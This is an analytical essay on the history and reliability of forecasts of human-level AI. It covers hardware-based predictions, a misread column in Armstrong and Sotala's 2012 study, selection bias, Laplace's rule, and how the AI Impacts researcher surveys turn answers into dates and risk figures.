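| 24 months | 1940s to 1970s | 33 | 2033 |
| 18 months | 1980s | 25 | 2025 |
| 12 months | Late 1990s | 17 | 2017 |

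Moravec predicted that $1,000 machines with the power of a brain would appear in the 2020s. His method is attractive because large errors about the brain hardly change the date. By his figures, the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, so scaling by neurons instead of size would have made *B* a hundred times smaller but moved the date by only 7 to 13 years.

The arithmetic gives a date for hardware. To turn it into a date for HLMI, a forecaster has to assume that once a cheap machine has the brain's computing power, programs that use it as well as the brain does will soon follow. Moravec had some evidence for this assumption. With 1 MIPS a program could track a white line, with 10 it could follow a patch of grey, and with 100 it could follow a road. He explained the slow progress of earlier decades by noting that between 1960 and 1990 researchers had used falling prices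 to buy more computers, not more powerful ones, so a typical AI program still ran at about 1 MIPS. But his examples stopped at about 10,000 MIPS, so he had none for the remaining 10,000-fold increase needed to match the brain.

To check his figure for the brain, Moravec calculated that Deep Blue processed chess moves like a machine of 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of that figure. The two figures are consistent if Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Moravec called that plausible, but nobody had measured it, and other fractions would have sounded just as plausible.

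The wiki article *Hans Moravec* reports two objections to his forecast. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the risks of AI, asks why a machine should need the same computing power as the brain. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, and nobody would use that figure to predict when machine intelligence will arrive. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has made forecasts of this type, estimates that training a program of roughly this size would require about 10³³ operations, which would take Moravec's machine 300 billion years. Moravec did expect factories to train robots on computers up to 1,000 times as powerful, but even these would need 300 million years.

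### Dates for hardware and dates for minds

Waltz did not make Moravec's assumption. He started from an estimate that the brain handles about 7 × 10¹⁹ bits a second, four million times as many as $20 million worth of his company's computers could handle. If computers became a thousand times as powerful every ten years, a $20 million machine would match that rate by 2012, and enough memory would be affordable by about 2017. He thought the hardware was probably the easiest part. He expected the software and the knowledge to take until well beyond 2017, and the finished machine might then need another twenty years to learn what an adult knows. His 2017 date was therefore for hardware, though Muehlhauser counts him among the forecasters of human-level machine intelligence (HLMI).

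Muehlhauser is right that these forecasts had little to do with the excitement about expert systems, but Waltz took his thousandfold rate from the stated goal of DARPA's Strategic Computing Initiative, so one of his numbers did come from the boom. His dates were similar to Moravec's, although his estimate of the brain's computing power was about 20,000 times as high, if one instruction handles 32 bits. He also assumed a budget of $20 million, which was 20,000 times Moravec's $1,000, so the two differences cancel out.

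Later lists of forecasts often don't distinguish between hardware as powerful as the brain and machines with human-level intelligence. The wiki *Timeline of AI timelines* gives 2010 as the date Moravec forecast in 1988. In his 1988 book, *Mind Children*, he expected a supercomputer to have the brain's power before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to have it by 2030. Readers still disagree about when he expected human-level intelligence to follow. Supercomputers did pass his estimate of the brain's power before 2010, but no human-level machine appeared.

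By 1998 he was arguing that nobody would use a $20 million computer to imitate one person when ordinary people cost so little, so AI would have to wait for cheap machines. This meant his forecast could survive if supercomputers reached his figure, as they were about to, without producing human-level AI. But the argument is hard to reconcile with his point in the same essay that a machine's learning can be copied. If one expensive computer can train a million cheap ones, it may be worth the price, and AI companies now spend billions of dollars on training for this reason.

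His hardware forecast has been fairly accurate. By about 2020, a computer that could perform 10¹⁴ operations a second (roughly 100 million MIPS) cost around $10,000, and prices have fallen since.

### Kurzweil and Legg

The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the method famous. In *Turing's Prophecy*, he states that computing speeds have doubled every 18 months since the card-reading machines of the 1890 census. But Moravec found that computing power for a given price rose only about a billionfold between 1900 and 1980, whereas doubling every 18 months would have multiplied it by 10¹⁶. In longer works, Kurzweil allowed for the pace to speed up, which fits the data better.

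*Timeline of AI timelines* lists 2023, 2049 and 2059 as Ray Kurzweil's forecasts from 2001. These were again dates for hardware, and he expected $1,000 to buy the computing power of one brain in 2023. He gave 2029 as the date for machines that could pass as human in a demanding version of the Turing test. According to AI Impacts, his book *The Singularity Is Near* places the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms human life, around 2045, largely by extrapolating hardware progress.

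Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, read Kurzweil around the turn of the century and adopted his expectation that computing power and data would keep growing exponentially. In 2009 he published a probability curve for roughly human-level AI, with its peak at 2025 and its average at 2028, and he left it unchanged in 2011. Neural networks had not yet had their breakthrough in image recognition, and few AI researchers wanted to discuss such dates in public. Legg's forecast went against the mood of his field, but not that of the futurists whose books and mailing lists he followed. From 2010 he also had a company to promote, although he had settled on his date years earlier.

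Legg's peak year has passed without HLMI. This counts only slightly against his forecast, because his curve implies a roughly 40% chance of HLMI by late 2026. His average of 2028 and Kurzweil's date of 2029 are still in the future, and they look less extreme than they once did. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on computing power centred on the 2030s, and that some leaders of AI companies expected general intelligence within one to four years. If Kurzweil's date proves right, it will be partly by luck, because he expected programmers to develop the software largely by studying the brain, and today's systems learned mostly from text.

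### What the bust counts against

The 1980s produced hardly any forecasts of human-level AI apart from the Fifth Generation's loosely worded goal, though people often cite the decade as the second time, after the 1960s, that such forecasts failed. Companies that bought expert systems learned that rules written for one job did not extend to the next, and that most systems saved far less than R1 did. Those results were evidence against the sellers' promises but not against Moravec's dates, which did not depend on expert systems.

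For the same reason, a boom in products is weak evidence that HLMI is near. Digital's $40 million a year was real, but nobody could learn from it how to handle Waltz's birds. A bust can still delay HLMI by cutting research funding, so forecasters have reason to watch the market, mainly to see what work will be funded.

People can also dismiss old forecasts too early. The writer Edmund Berkeley expected machines to work as stenographers, translators and psychiatrists, and Brooks once cited this in an article as an example of unwarranted optimism. Looking back at the article 37 years later, Brooks conceded that Berkeley's idea had aged well.

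## Has human-level AI always been forecast about twenty years away?

People often dismiss forecasts of HLMI because such machines have always been predicted to be twenty years away. The saying has some basis, since Good predicted twenty years in 1958 and Simon did the same in 1960. People still cite a statistical version of it from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012), which reported that forecasters most often place human-level AI 15 to 25 years in the future. The paper also reported that experts do this just as much as everyone else, but that finding came from a misread spreadsheet.

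### How 95 statements became 95 dates

The data came from the Singularity Institute (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), a group concerned with advanced AI. It commissioned Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter to search the literature since 1950 for predictions about AI. They found 257, of which 95 gave some date for human-level AI.

The 95 forecasts took many forms, so Armstrong turned each into a single year, its "median" date.

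| What the forecaster gave | What Armstrong recorded |
|---|---|
| A range of years | The midpoint, rounded down |
| A year with a 50% chance | That year |
| The views of several experts | The date given by the median expert |
| Only a date for a machine somewhat below or above human level | That date, without adjustment |

He left dates of the last kind unchanged because the collection held about as many forecasts of lesser machines as of greater ones. He also had to judge whether a phrase such as "within forty years" meant a range, with its midpoint twenty years away, or a deadline forty years away. Some of the twenty-year forecasts may therefore result from how he converted such phrases into dates.

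Armstrong and Sotala then compared 62 forecasts they classed as expert with 33 they classed as being by journalists, writers and other amateurs. Of the expert forecasts, 21 (34%) named a date 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 (39%) of the amateur ones. The graphs of lead times for the two groups looked almost identical, and a graph of the 15 forecasts that had already failed looked much the same. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that experts knew more than amateurs about the date, and they advised much more uncertainty about any such forecast.

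They mentioned a cynical explanation for the peak at around twenty years. A researcher who names such a date can claim to be working on something that will soon matter, but nobody can prove the forecast wrong during the researcher's career. They also drew on studies of expert judgment, which find that experts do well when a task repeats and they quickly learn whether they were right. Someone forecasting HLMI may wait decades for an answer. This argument doesn't depend on the 95 forecasts, so the error in how Armstrong and Sotala sorted them doesn't affect it.

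### The misread column

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each forecaster had arrived at a date, for example by a causal model or a philosophical argument. One of these, headed "expert authority", marked exactly 62 forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had apparently mistaken this column for a list of experts.

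The label "expert" seems to have covered experts who relied on intuition without giving reasons, as well as amateurs who relied on what experts had told them. An expert who gave an argument could therefore end up among the "non-experts". Brooks, Kurzweil, Good, Moravec and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber all appeared in both groups. Darrach, the journalist who wrote about Shakey for *Life*, counted as an expert, and Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, did not. Grace found only about ten entries obviously in the wrong group, but she had other doubts about thirty more.

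Armstrong and Sotala had actually found that forecasts based on "expert authority" resembled the rest. Grace thought this was very weak evidence that arguments have little influence on the dates people forecast, because whether people mention their reasons on a given occasion is fairly random. Kurzweil, for example, gives much the same date whether or not he brings up the growth of computing power.

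Grace did not have time to classify everyone and repeat the analysis. Armstrong supplied new figures for four groups, separating researchers who aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) from other AI researchers. He did not give the size of each group, but the last column below shows the smallest counts that would produce his percentages. These counts also add up to his totals.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead | Counts that fit |
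|---|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% | 7 and 1 of 13 |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% | 6 and 5 of 22 |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% | 7 and 3 of 15 |
| Others | 13% | 50% | 1 and 4 of 8 |
| All | 36% | 22% | 21 and 13 of 58 |

The groups no longer look alike, but Armstrong himself called the data "incredibly sparse". If these counts are right, there are only eight people in the "others" group. Even if AGI researchers and other AI researchers were equally likely to name dates 10 to 25 years ahead, chance would produce a gap at least this wide, in the same direction, about one time in nine.

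Armstrong still saw a clear preference for dates 10 to 25 years ahead in every group except the "others", but it was weaker than the original peak. In the 2012 study, 36% of all forecasts fell within a ten-year span, while in the new figures the same share fell within a fifteen-year span.

The correction removes the evidence that experts and amateurs forecast alike, but it does not show that experts forecast better. AGI researchers gave dates much like those of futurists, so enthusiasm for the subject may have influenced the dates more than technical knowledge did. Nobody can yet say which group was most accurate, because most of the dates are still in the future.

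### How the finding outlived its correction

Nine years after Grace published the correction, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the claim that expert predictions "are indistinguishable from non-expert predictions" and the finding about 15 to 25 years. In 2026 Sarma and colleagues quoted the same result in their RAND report as evidence that AGI forecasts are hard to check. An appendix to that report also describes the 95 forecasts as early expert surveys, although most were statements by individuals, and Armstrong and Sotala never claimed that all of them came from experts.

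Both groups cite a 2015 reprint of the study, published the year before Grace's correction, which may be why they missed the error. The error does little harm to their conclusions. Shah and colleagues wanted to show that nobody should be confident of a particular timeline, and the wide disagreement among forecasters supports this without any comparison of experts and amateurs. The error would matter more to a minister choosing whom to consult, who could conclude from either document that AI researchers know no more about the date than journalists do. This study provides no evidence for that claim, though it may be true.

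### Do people forecast AI just in time to save themselves?

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular suspicion that AI forecasters are motivated by the hope that a superhuman machine will rescue them from death. The mislabelled column did not affect this test. Pattie Maes of MIT and the journalist Joel Garreau had noticed that people tend to expect wonderful technologies within their own lifetimes. Kevin Kelly, an editor at *Wired* magazine, turned this into a law in *The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007). He defined the point as the latest date at which a prediction can come true while the person who made it is still alive.

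Armstrong and Sotala could estimate when the forecaster would die for 55 forecasts. If the law held strictly, the forecast dates would cluster around those years. Only 12 of the 55 (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death. That is hardly more than chance, since about nine would fall in that ten-year window if the 55 dates were spread evenly over the sixty years around the expected death.

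Age provides another test, because under the strict law older people would give much shorter lead times. A 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 would forecast AI in fifty years, and a 60-year-old would forecast it in about twenty. AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* uses a later version of the same data and reports a correlation of −0.017 between age and lead time, which is practically zero.

These results count against the strict law, but a looser version, that people merely expect AI before they die, is harder to rule out. A 40-year-old who expects AI in twenty years fits it even with no fear of death, and Minsky fit it when he said "within our lifetime" at 33. The looser law would appear to hold in any group of fairly young people who expected AI in about twenty years, whatever their reasons.

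### What the cleaned data show

AI Impacts later edited the 95 forecasts down to 65. It removed duplicates, survey results that the collectors had counted as one person's forecast, statements that were not about general AI, and forecasts that the same person had made less than ten years apart. It also added a few forecasts that the collectors had missed.

They replaced Armstrong's single date with two: the latest year for which a forecaster had said or implied that human-level AI would probably not exist yet, and the earliest year for which the forecaster had said or implied that it probably would. This avoids a problem with midpoints, which can put "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart. But someone who expects AI by 2020 and is asked only about 2060 will say yes, and the data will show 2060. The dates by which AI would "probably exist" are therefore often later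 than the year the forecaster would actually give even odds.

On this measure the median lead time was 30 years, not 20. Six forecasts from before 1980 all had shorter lead times than that. If each had an even chance of falling below the median, the chance that all six would is (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%, so early forecasters were probably more optimistic than later ones. Lead times have otherwise changed little. The correlation between the year of a forecast and its lead time is only 0.13, and lead times have similar distributions in forecasts from before and after 2000.

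The evidence still doesn't support "always". Most of the 65 forecasts were made within twenty years of one another, so the similarity between earlier and later forecasts mainly describes the 1990s and 2000s. For much of the 1970s and 1980s, hardly anyone published a date for human-level AI.

### Who speaks in public

Most of the 65 forecasts were volunteered, which leaves them open to selection bias. To estimate the size of this bias, AI Impacts compared the volunteered statements with surveys of similar people, who gave forecasts because they were asked.

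| Survey | Median date in the survey | Median date in similar public statements |
|---|---|---|
| Alexander Kruel's interviews, AI researchers | 2062 | 2051 |
| Kruel's interviews, AGI researchers | 2031 | 2033 |
| AGI-09, AGI researchers | 2040 | 2033 |
| Bainbridge, mostly people outside AI | 2085 | 2062 |

In three other surveys of mixed groups, the median date fell within the range suggested by the statements. Overall, AI Impacts estimated that surveys gave dates about a decade later than statements did. This figure is rough, and AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* puts the difference at less than a decade. Kruel's interviews are also included in both the surveys and the statements. Armstrong and Sotala had also found later dates in surveys, but AI Impacts objects that they compared statements mostly from recent decades with survey answers from 1973.

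One likely reason for the difference is that people tend to state beliefs that they think others do not share, and an early date for HLMI is bigger news than a distant one. In an invented example, 20 of 100 researchers expect HLMI in 10 to 25 years and 80 expect it later. If 10 of the 20 publish their forecasts but only 4 of the 80 do, about 71% of the published forecasts will fall in the 10-to-25-year range, although only 20% of the researchers hold that view.

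Now suppose that after years of disappointment only 10 of the 100 still expect HLMI in 10 to 25 years. On average the group will publish 5 early forecasts and 4.5 late ones, so the early share falls to 53%. Half of the optimists have changed their minds, but most published forecasts still give a date about twenty years away. Public lead times can stay fairly steady while opinion in the field changes, because a date around twenty years off is always interesting enough to publish.

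Surveys reduce this bias but do not remove it. People who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, and more likely still to work on AGI. In the cleaned data, the median date in statements made since 2000 was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts*, about 80% of known surveys addressed one or both of these groups, and the combined forecasts may be too early by decades. The size of this error is less certain than the gap between surveys and statements. AGI researchers may expect earlier dates because they were optimists when they joined the field, or because they know something that others do not.

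*Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a historical study of AI predictions, adds that people who agree to answer a survey about AGI probably already think the subject is worth discussing. Müller and Bostrom had acknowledged the same problem in their own survey. The study also argues that if many respondents share the beliefs of futurists, a survey can make those beliefs look like independent scientific opinion. This is a reason to ask who answered a survey, but it doesn't show that the futurists were wrong.

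### A few circles of acquaintances

Even 65 forecasts would be a useful sample if 65 people had reached their dates separately. Muehlhauser sorted them by where they came from and found that about 70% belonged to three categories:

- 5 were by the earliest AI scientists, from before 1971.
- 18 were by futurists who formed a fairly close circle in the 1990s, many of them on mailing lists such as Extropy Chat and SL4.
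- 23 came from Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012.

He gives the number of remaining forecasts as 29, but it must be 19 if the total is 65.

The futurists read and responded to one another, so 18 similar dates from them are much weaker evidence than 18 dates reached independently. Kruel's interviewees were more varied and included the mathematician Timothy Gowers, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson and Shane Legg of DeepMind. But they all answered similar questions within a two-year period, so their answers cannot show how lead times changed over the decades.

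The collectors also had ties to the people whose forecasts they collected. MIRI, which commissioned the search, had created LessWrong, the website where most of Kruel's interviews appeared. MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky was active on Extropy Chat. Muehlhauser suspects that collectors who mixed with machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. Just by reading histories of the field, he found several forecasts that the collection lacked.

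### Why failed forecasts have short lead times

Armstrong and Sotala thought it worrying that recent forecasts looked like the 15 that had failed. But a forecast made in 1995 could only have failed by 2012 if its lead time was under 17 years. A fifty-year forecast made in 1995 might be just as wrong, but nobody would know until 2045.

Suppose that every ten years from 1960 to 2010, four people forecast HLMI, with lead times of 10, 20, 40 and 80 years.

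| Lead time | Forecasts made | Failed by 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 6 | 5 |
| 20 years | 6 | 4 |
| 40 years | 6 | 2 |
| 80 years | 6 | 0 |

The average lead time of all 24 forecasts is 37.5 years, but for the 11 failures it is 19. In this example nobody has a bias towards twenty years. The failures have short lead times only because the long forecasts have not had time to fail.

A list of failed forecasts will therefore always make it look as if people who predict HLMI say "twenty years" and are wrong. Having the same lead time as those failures is also weak evidence against a new forecast. If HLMI arrives in 2046, people who say "twenty years" in 2026 will be right, even though their forecasts have the same lead time as Simon's.

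### An honest forecaster who always says twenty years

A forecaster who gives the same lead time decade after decade seems not to be learning anything. But some events have no schedule. Suppose that HLMI requires one new idea, and that every year there is the same chance *p* that somebody has it. The chance that nobody has had it after *t* years is (1 − *p*) to the power *t*. The even-odds date comes when this falls to one half, so

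*t* = ln 2 / −ln(1 − *p*)

With a yearly chance of 3.4%, *t* is 20 years, so in 1966 this forecaster predicts 1986. If the idea has not come by then, the chance for each coming year is still 3.4%, so the forecaster predicts 2006 and, in 2006, 2026 if it still has not come. The predicted date moves even though the forecaster's opinion about the problem has not changed.

Armstrong and Sotala distinguish projects that need "grind" from those that need insight, which shows when this model might apply. Grind is a large amount of ordinary work, and managers can often estimate how long it will take. But mathematicians rarely predict when someone will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859, because they cannot tell how close anyone is to the decisive idea. McCarthy saw AI as the second kind of project when he said it would need 1.7 Einsteins.

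If human-level AI requires only steady work and no new insight, the forecast lead time should shrink by about a year every year. Forecasts based on the price of computing assume that no new insight is needed, but Armstrong and Sotala point out that many of these forecasters never show this.

The constant-chance model also has a weakness, because the forecaster treats 3.4% as certain. If the yearly chance had been 3.4% since the Dartmouth conference of 1956, the chance of getting through the 70 years to 2026 without HLMI would have been about 9%. If the yearly chance had been 1%, it would have been 49%. The long wait is therefore about 5.6 times as probable under the lower figure, and someone who considered both equally likely in 1956 should now strongly prefer 1%. At that rate, the even-odds date is 69 years away. A forecaster who takes the failures seriously should lengthen the forecast,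 unless there is other evidence that HLMI has come closer.

### Laplace's rule

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace found a way to learn from repeated failure without knowing *p*. If every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start, then after *n* years without success the chance of success in the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). The chance of another failure is therefore (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). If that year fails too, the chance that the following year also fails is (*n* + 2)/(*n* + 3), and so on. When we multiply these fractions for *m* years, almost everything cancels, and the chance of *m* more failures is

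(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *m* + 1)

This equals one half when *m* is *n* + 1, so after *n* years of failure the even-odds date is *n* + 1 years away. After seventy years, for example, it is seventy-one years away.

The table compares this rule, counted from 1956, with a constant yearly chance and with a fixed date of 2030, which a forecaster might get from a trend in computing.

| Year of the forecast | Constant chance of 3.4% | Laplace's rule | Fixed date |
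|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 20 years (1986) | 11 years (1977) | 64 years (2030) |
| 1986 | 20 years (2006) | 31 years (2017) | 44 years (2030) |
| 2006 | 20 years (2026) | 51 years (2057) | 24 years (2030) |
| 2026 | 20 years (2046) | 71 years (2097) | 4 years (2030) |

Laplace's rule uses no information about AI except that it has not succeeded yet, and its absurd starting point would have given HLMI an even chance of arriving in the first year after Dartmouth. Tom Davidson, whose work Shah and colleagues cite, also set aside how AI is developing, but he reasoned more carefully from comparable cases. In 2021 he estimated an 8% chance of AGI by 2036. Laplace's rule gives 19% for the same period, so the assumptions about the starting point still matter 65 years after Dartmouth.

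The rule also treats every year as an equal attempt, although far more people work on AI now than in 1956. If we count effort instead of years, the rule gives even odds of success by the time researchers have put in about as much effort again as in the whole past. If effort has long been doubling every twenty years, total effort also doubles every twenty years, and the rule gives a lead time of twenty years whenever someone applies it. A forecaster could therefore learn from every failure and still always say "twenty years", because the growth in effort offsets the lengthening record of failure.

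This version is easy to abuse because the answer depends entirely on how the forecaster measures effort. Membership of SIGART, the AI interest group whose growth Haigh tracked, roughly doubled in the four years to 1973. A forecaster who measured effort by membership would have given HLMI even odds of arriving by about 1977.

### When a constant lead time is a fault

Whether a repeated "twenty years" is a mistake depends on the forecaster's stated reason for it. A forecaster who extrapolates a date from a trend should keep roughly the same date while the trend holds. Moravec did this in his hardware forecasts of 1988 and 1998, so his lead time shrank. If such a forecaster postpones the date by a year every year, the date must rest on something other than the trend.

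Good's case is less clear. By 1970 he had postponed his date by 16 years. According to Shah and colleagues, his 1970 forecast relied on an estimate of the number of neurons in the brain and on electronic parts continuing to shrink. Parts had kept shrinking throughout the 1960s, so miniaturisation alone does not explain the delay, though his more ambitious target might explain some of it. When a forecaster postpones a date, the new date deserves less trust if none of the assumptions behind it changed.

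A forecaster who is waiting for an insight can repeat the same lead time without contradiction, but should give that reason and state the chance of finding the insight in any given year. After several decades, the forecaster also needs to explain why the failures so far have not lowered that chance, for example because many more people are now looking for the insight.

It is harder to accuse a whole field of this fault. Different people made the forecasts of 1960 and 2010, and they had seen different results, so the later forecasters were not postponing a date of their own. Published lead times could also stay steady while opinion in the field changed, because they depend on who speaks in public.

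The repeated surveys of AI researchers that Grace led are a better test of whether the lead time stays constant, and they show that it does not. Shah and colleagues list even-odds dates of 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023, so the lead time fell from 45 years to 38 and then to 24. In the December 2024 round it was about 18. If respondents had kept to a fixed date, the lead time would have fallen by 7 years between 2016 and 2023, but it fell by 21. The researchers were not repeating "twenty years" out of habit, though the mood of 2023 may have carried them away.

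## What do surveys of AI researchers measure when they ask about dates and risks?

Most of what people know about AI researchers' expectations comes from surveys by AI Impacts, Katja Grace's project. In 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, it asked people who publish at leading AI venues nearly the same questions. The press usually reports the results as a year, such as 2047, and a percentage, such as 5%.

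Earlier polls are hard to compare with these or with one another. The 1972 poll offered a few ranges of years. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups by what year the chance would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the median answer for 50% was 2040. In 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked 296 machine learning researchers when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. The researchers gave this a 50% chance by 2060. The two surveys asked different people about different machines, so the later date doesn't necessarily mean that researchers had become less confident.

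### From three answers to a year

AI Impacts asks about dates in two ways. In the fixed-years version, respondents give the chance that HLMI will be feasible within, for example, 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities version, they say when the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. Either way, each person supplies three pairs of a year and a probability. Analysts then fit a continuous curve to each person's answers and combine the curves, and both steps require judgment (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

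In an invented example, Marta Lind answers in October 2023 that the chance of HLMI is 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 75% within 50. Grace's team fits gamma distributions, a family of curves that can start slowly, steepen and then level off. In a simple member of the family, the chance of HLMI within *t* years is

*F*(*t*) = 1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

A larger *θ* stretches the curve towards later dates. A computer finds the curve that passes closest to the three answers. A full fit also adjusts the shape, which this example keeps fixed. For Lind, *θ* = 18.5 fits well.

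| Years ahead | Lind's answer | Fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 10.3% |
| 20 | 30% | 29.4% |
| 50 | 75% | 75.2% |

The curve reaches 50% after 31 years, so Lind's even-odds date is 2054, a year she never mentioned. This isn't a problem, because the date lies between two of her answers, and a straight line between them would give 33 years instead of 31.

Jonas Haas is more sceptical and answers 2%, 5% and 20%. His answers don't reach 50%, so his even-odds date has to be extrapolated. With *θ* = 60, the same kind of curve comes within one percentage point of all his answers and reaches 50% after 101 years. A curve with a constant yearly chance misses his answers by at most 3.5 points and reaches 50% after 155 years. The first curve fits better, but three rounded guesses are weak evidence for choosing between dates 54 years apart.

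The team combines the responses by averaging everyone's probabilities for each year. Suppose a third person, Abena Osei, gives a 50% chance of HLMI within 10 years.

| | Chance within 6 years | Chance within 29 years |
|---|---|---|
| Osei | 26% | 95% |
| Lind | 4% | 46% |
| Haas | Under 1% | 9% |
| Average | 10% | 50% |

The group reaches even odds after 29 years, close to Lind's date, but it reaches 10% after only six years, almost entirely because of Osei. The actual 2023 result, a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027, therefore does not mean that a typical researcher gave it a 10% chance by then. The average would be the same if one researcher in ten were certain of HLMI by 2027 and the rest thought it impossible.

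### Four rounds

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, published in September 2026, reports on the latest round. AI Impacts describes the survey as the largest of AI researchers at the time, although its own 2023 round had 2,778 respondents. According to Portfolio.hu, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six venues in 2023. It received 2,052 responses and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. They answered in December 2024, 21 months before the report appeared.

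| Asked in | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | About 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

Sarma and colleagues give 2060 instead of 2059 for the 2022 round, and the often quoted jump of 13 years starts from 2060.

### Fifty-six years between two questions

AI Impacts defines both HLMI and FAOL in terms of machines that work better and more cheaply than people, so FAOL should be possible once HLMI exists. Yet the dates from the latest round are 56 years apart. Different respondents answered the two questions, so no individual gave inconsistent answers. But the team assigned the questions at random, so the two groups should hold much the same views, and the gap must come mostly from how the team asked the questions.

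According to Portfolio.hu, the researchers who ran the survey think that the different definitions and wording may account for part of the gap. The order of questions is another possible cause. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimate when machines could take over several occupations, including AI research, and after picturing a surgeon's working day they may find full automation harder to imagine. Respondents may also think of desk work when they read "every task", while "every occupation" includes nurses and plumbers. Some may have considered laws, or customers who prefer people, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible. Dates for FAOL also depend heavily on the choice of curve, because many respondents, like Haas, expect it long after the last year in the question. A survey that asked some people about FAOL without the list of occupations would test whether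 the order of questions contributes to the gap.

Answers also depend on whether the survey fixes the years or the probabilities. In the first round, respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities implied later dates than those who were given probabilities and asked for years. The team has used both versions ever since and pools the answers, which keeps the series consistent but does not show which version comes closer to what researchers believe.

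Over eight years of AI progress, the forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by 19 years, about a third of the gap between that date and the one for full automation of labor (FAOL). Because the answer depends so much on which question is asked, the year itself deserves little trust. Changes between survey rounds are more informative because the wording stayed nearly the same, but they can also conflict. Between 2016 and 2022, the HLMI date moved two years earlier while the FAOL date moved about 26 years later.

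### What changed between 2022 and 2023

The third round came after what AI Impacts calls "an eventful fourteen months". OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, and reported that GPT-4 scored around the top tenth on a simulated bar exam, while its predecessor had scored around the bottom tenth. That spring, thousands of people signed a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, and hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Respondents surveyed that October expected HLMI 13 years earlier than the previous group had, and FAOL 48 years earlier.

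The question's wording hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, so it cannot explain why the expected date for HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The team did broaden its sample. In 2022 it contacted authors from two machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, and in 2023 it added four more venues, some of which cover a wider range of AI. *Many Artificial Intelligence Researchers Think There's A Chance AI Could Destroy Humanity* (Felton, 2024) quotes the team describing the new group as "a similar participant pool", and a rough calculation supports this. If half of the 2023 respondents came from the old venues and still expected HLMI in 2060, the other half would have had to expect it in the mid-2030s to bring the combined date to 2047. People who publish at neighbouring conferences, and often at the same ones, are unlikely to differ by 25 years. The date also moved five years earlier in the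 next round, when the team used the same six venues.

The remaining possible explanations are the new results and the new mood. The mood included alarm and excitement, and the survey gives some evidence about the alarm. The public letters were about danger, so if they had influenced the answers, estimates of risk should have risen first. But according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answers to its questions about extinction were the same in 2023 as in 2022. A median can stay the same when answers shift slightly, since most people answer in round numbers. Still, researchers moved their dates earlier by more than a decade without noticeably raising their estimates of extinction risk.

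It is harder to tell whether excitement or evidence moved the dates. If researchers were responding to what language models could do, their dates for language tasks should have moved most. Felton reports that the date for a program that writes a bestselling novel moved from after 2050 to just before 2030, and that other language tasks moved by similar amounts. These shifts are hard to reconcile with an average change of one year over all 32 tasks. That average implies a total of 32 years, and the novel alone would account for more than 20 of them. The team itself reports more modestly that 21 of the 32 tasks are now expected earlier.

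In the December 2024 round, researchers' dates moved earlier again, though by less than half as much as in the previous round, over a similar interval. If the shock of ChatGPT had merely carried researchers away, their dates might have moved later as they got used to it. The further shift therefore fits a lasting response to evidence somewhat better than a passing enthusiasm. It would also fit a lasting enthusiasm, because investment and publicity kept growing too. A better test would survey researchers who saw the same results in different surroundings, or survey the same people every few weeks so that a change could be matched to a particular release or letter.

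### What 5% and 10% refer to

In its main question on risk, AI Impacts asks how likely progress in AI is to one day lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version specifies human inability to control advanced AI as the cause, and a third adds a limit of 100 years. AI Impacts shows each respondent one version, chosen at random.

| Version in 2023 | Median | Mean |
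|---|---|---|
| Any future AI advances | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control AI | 10% | 19.4% |
| Any advances, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |

The median answer to the second version should be no higher than the median answer to the first, because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity. It was twice as high, probably because respondents found the outcome easier to imagine when the question supplied a cause. A change of wording can evidently have this effect without adding any information about the risk.

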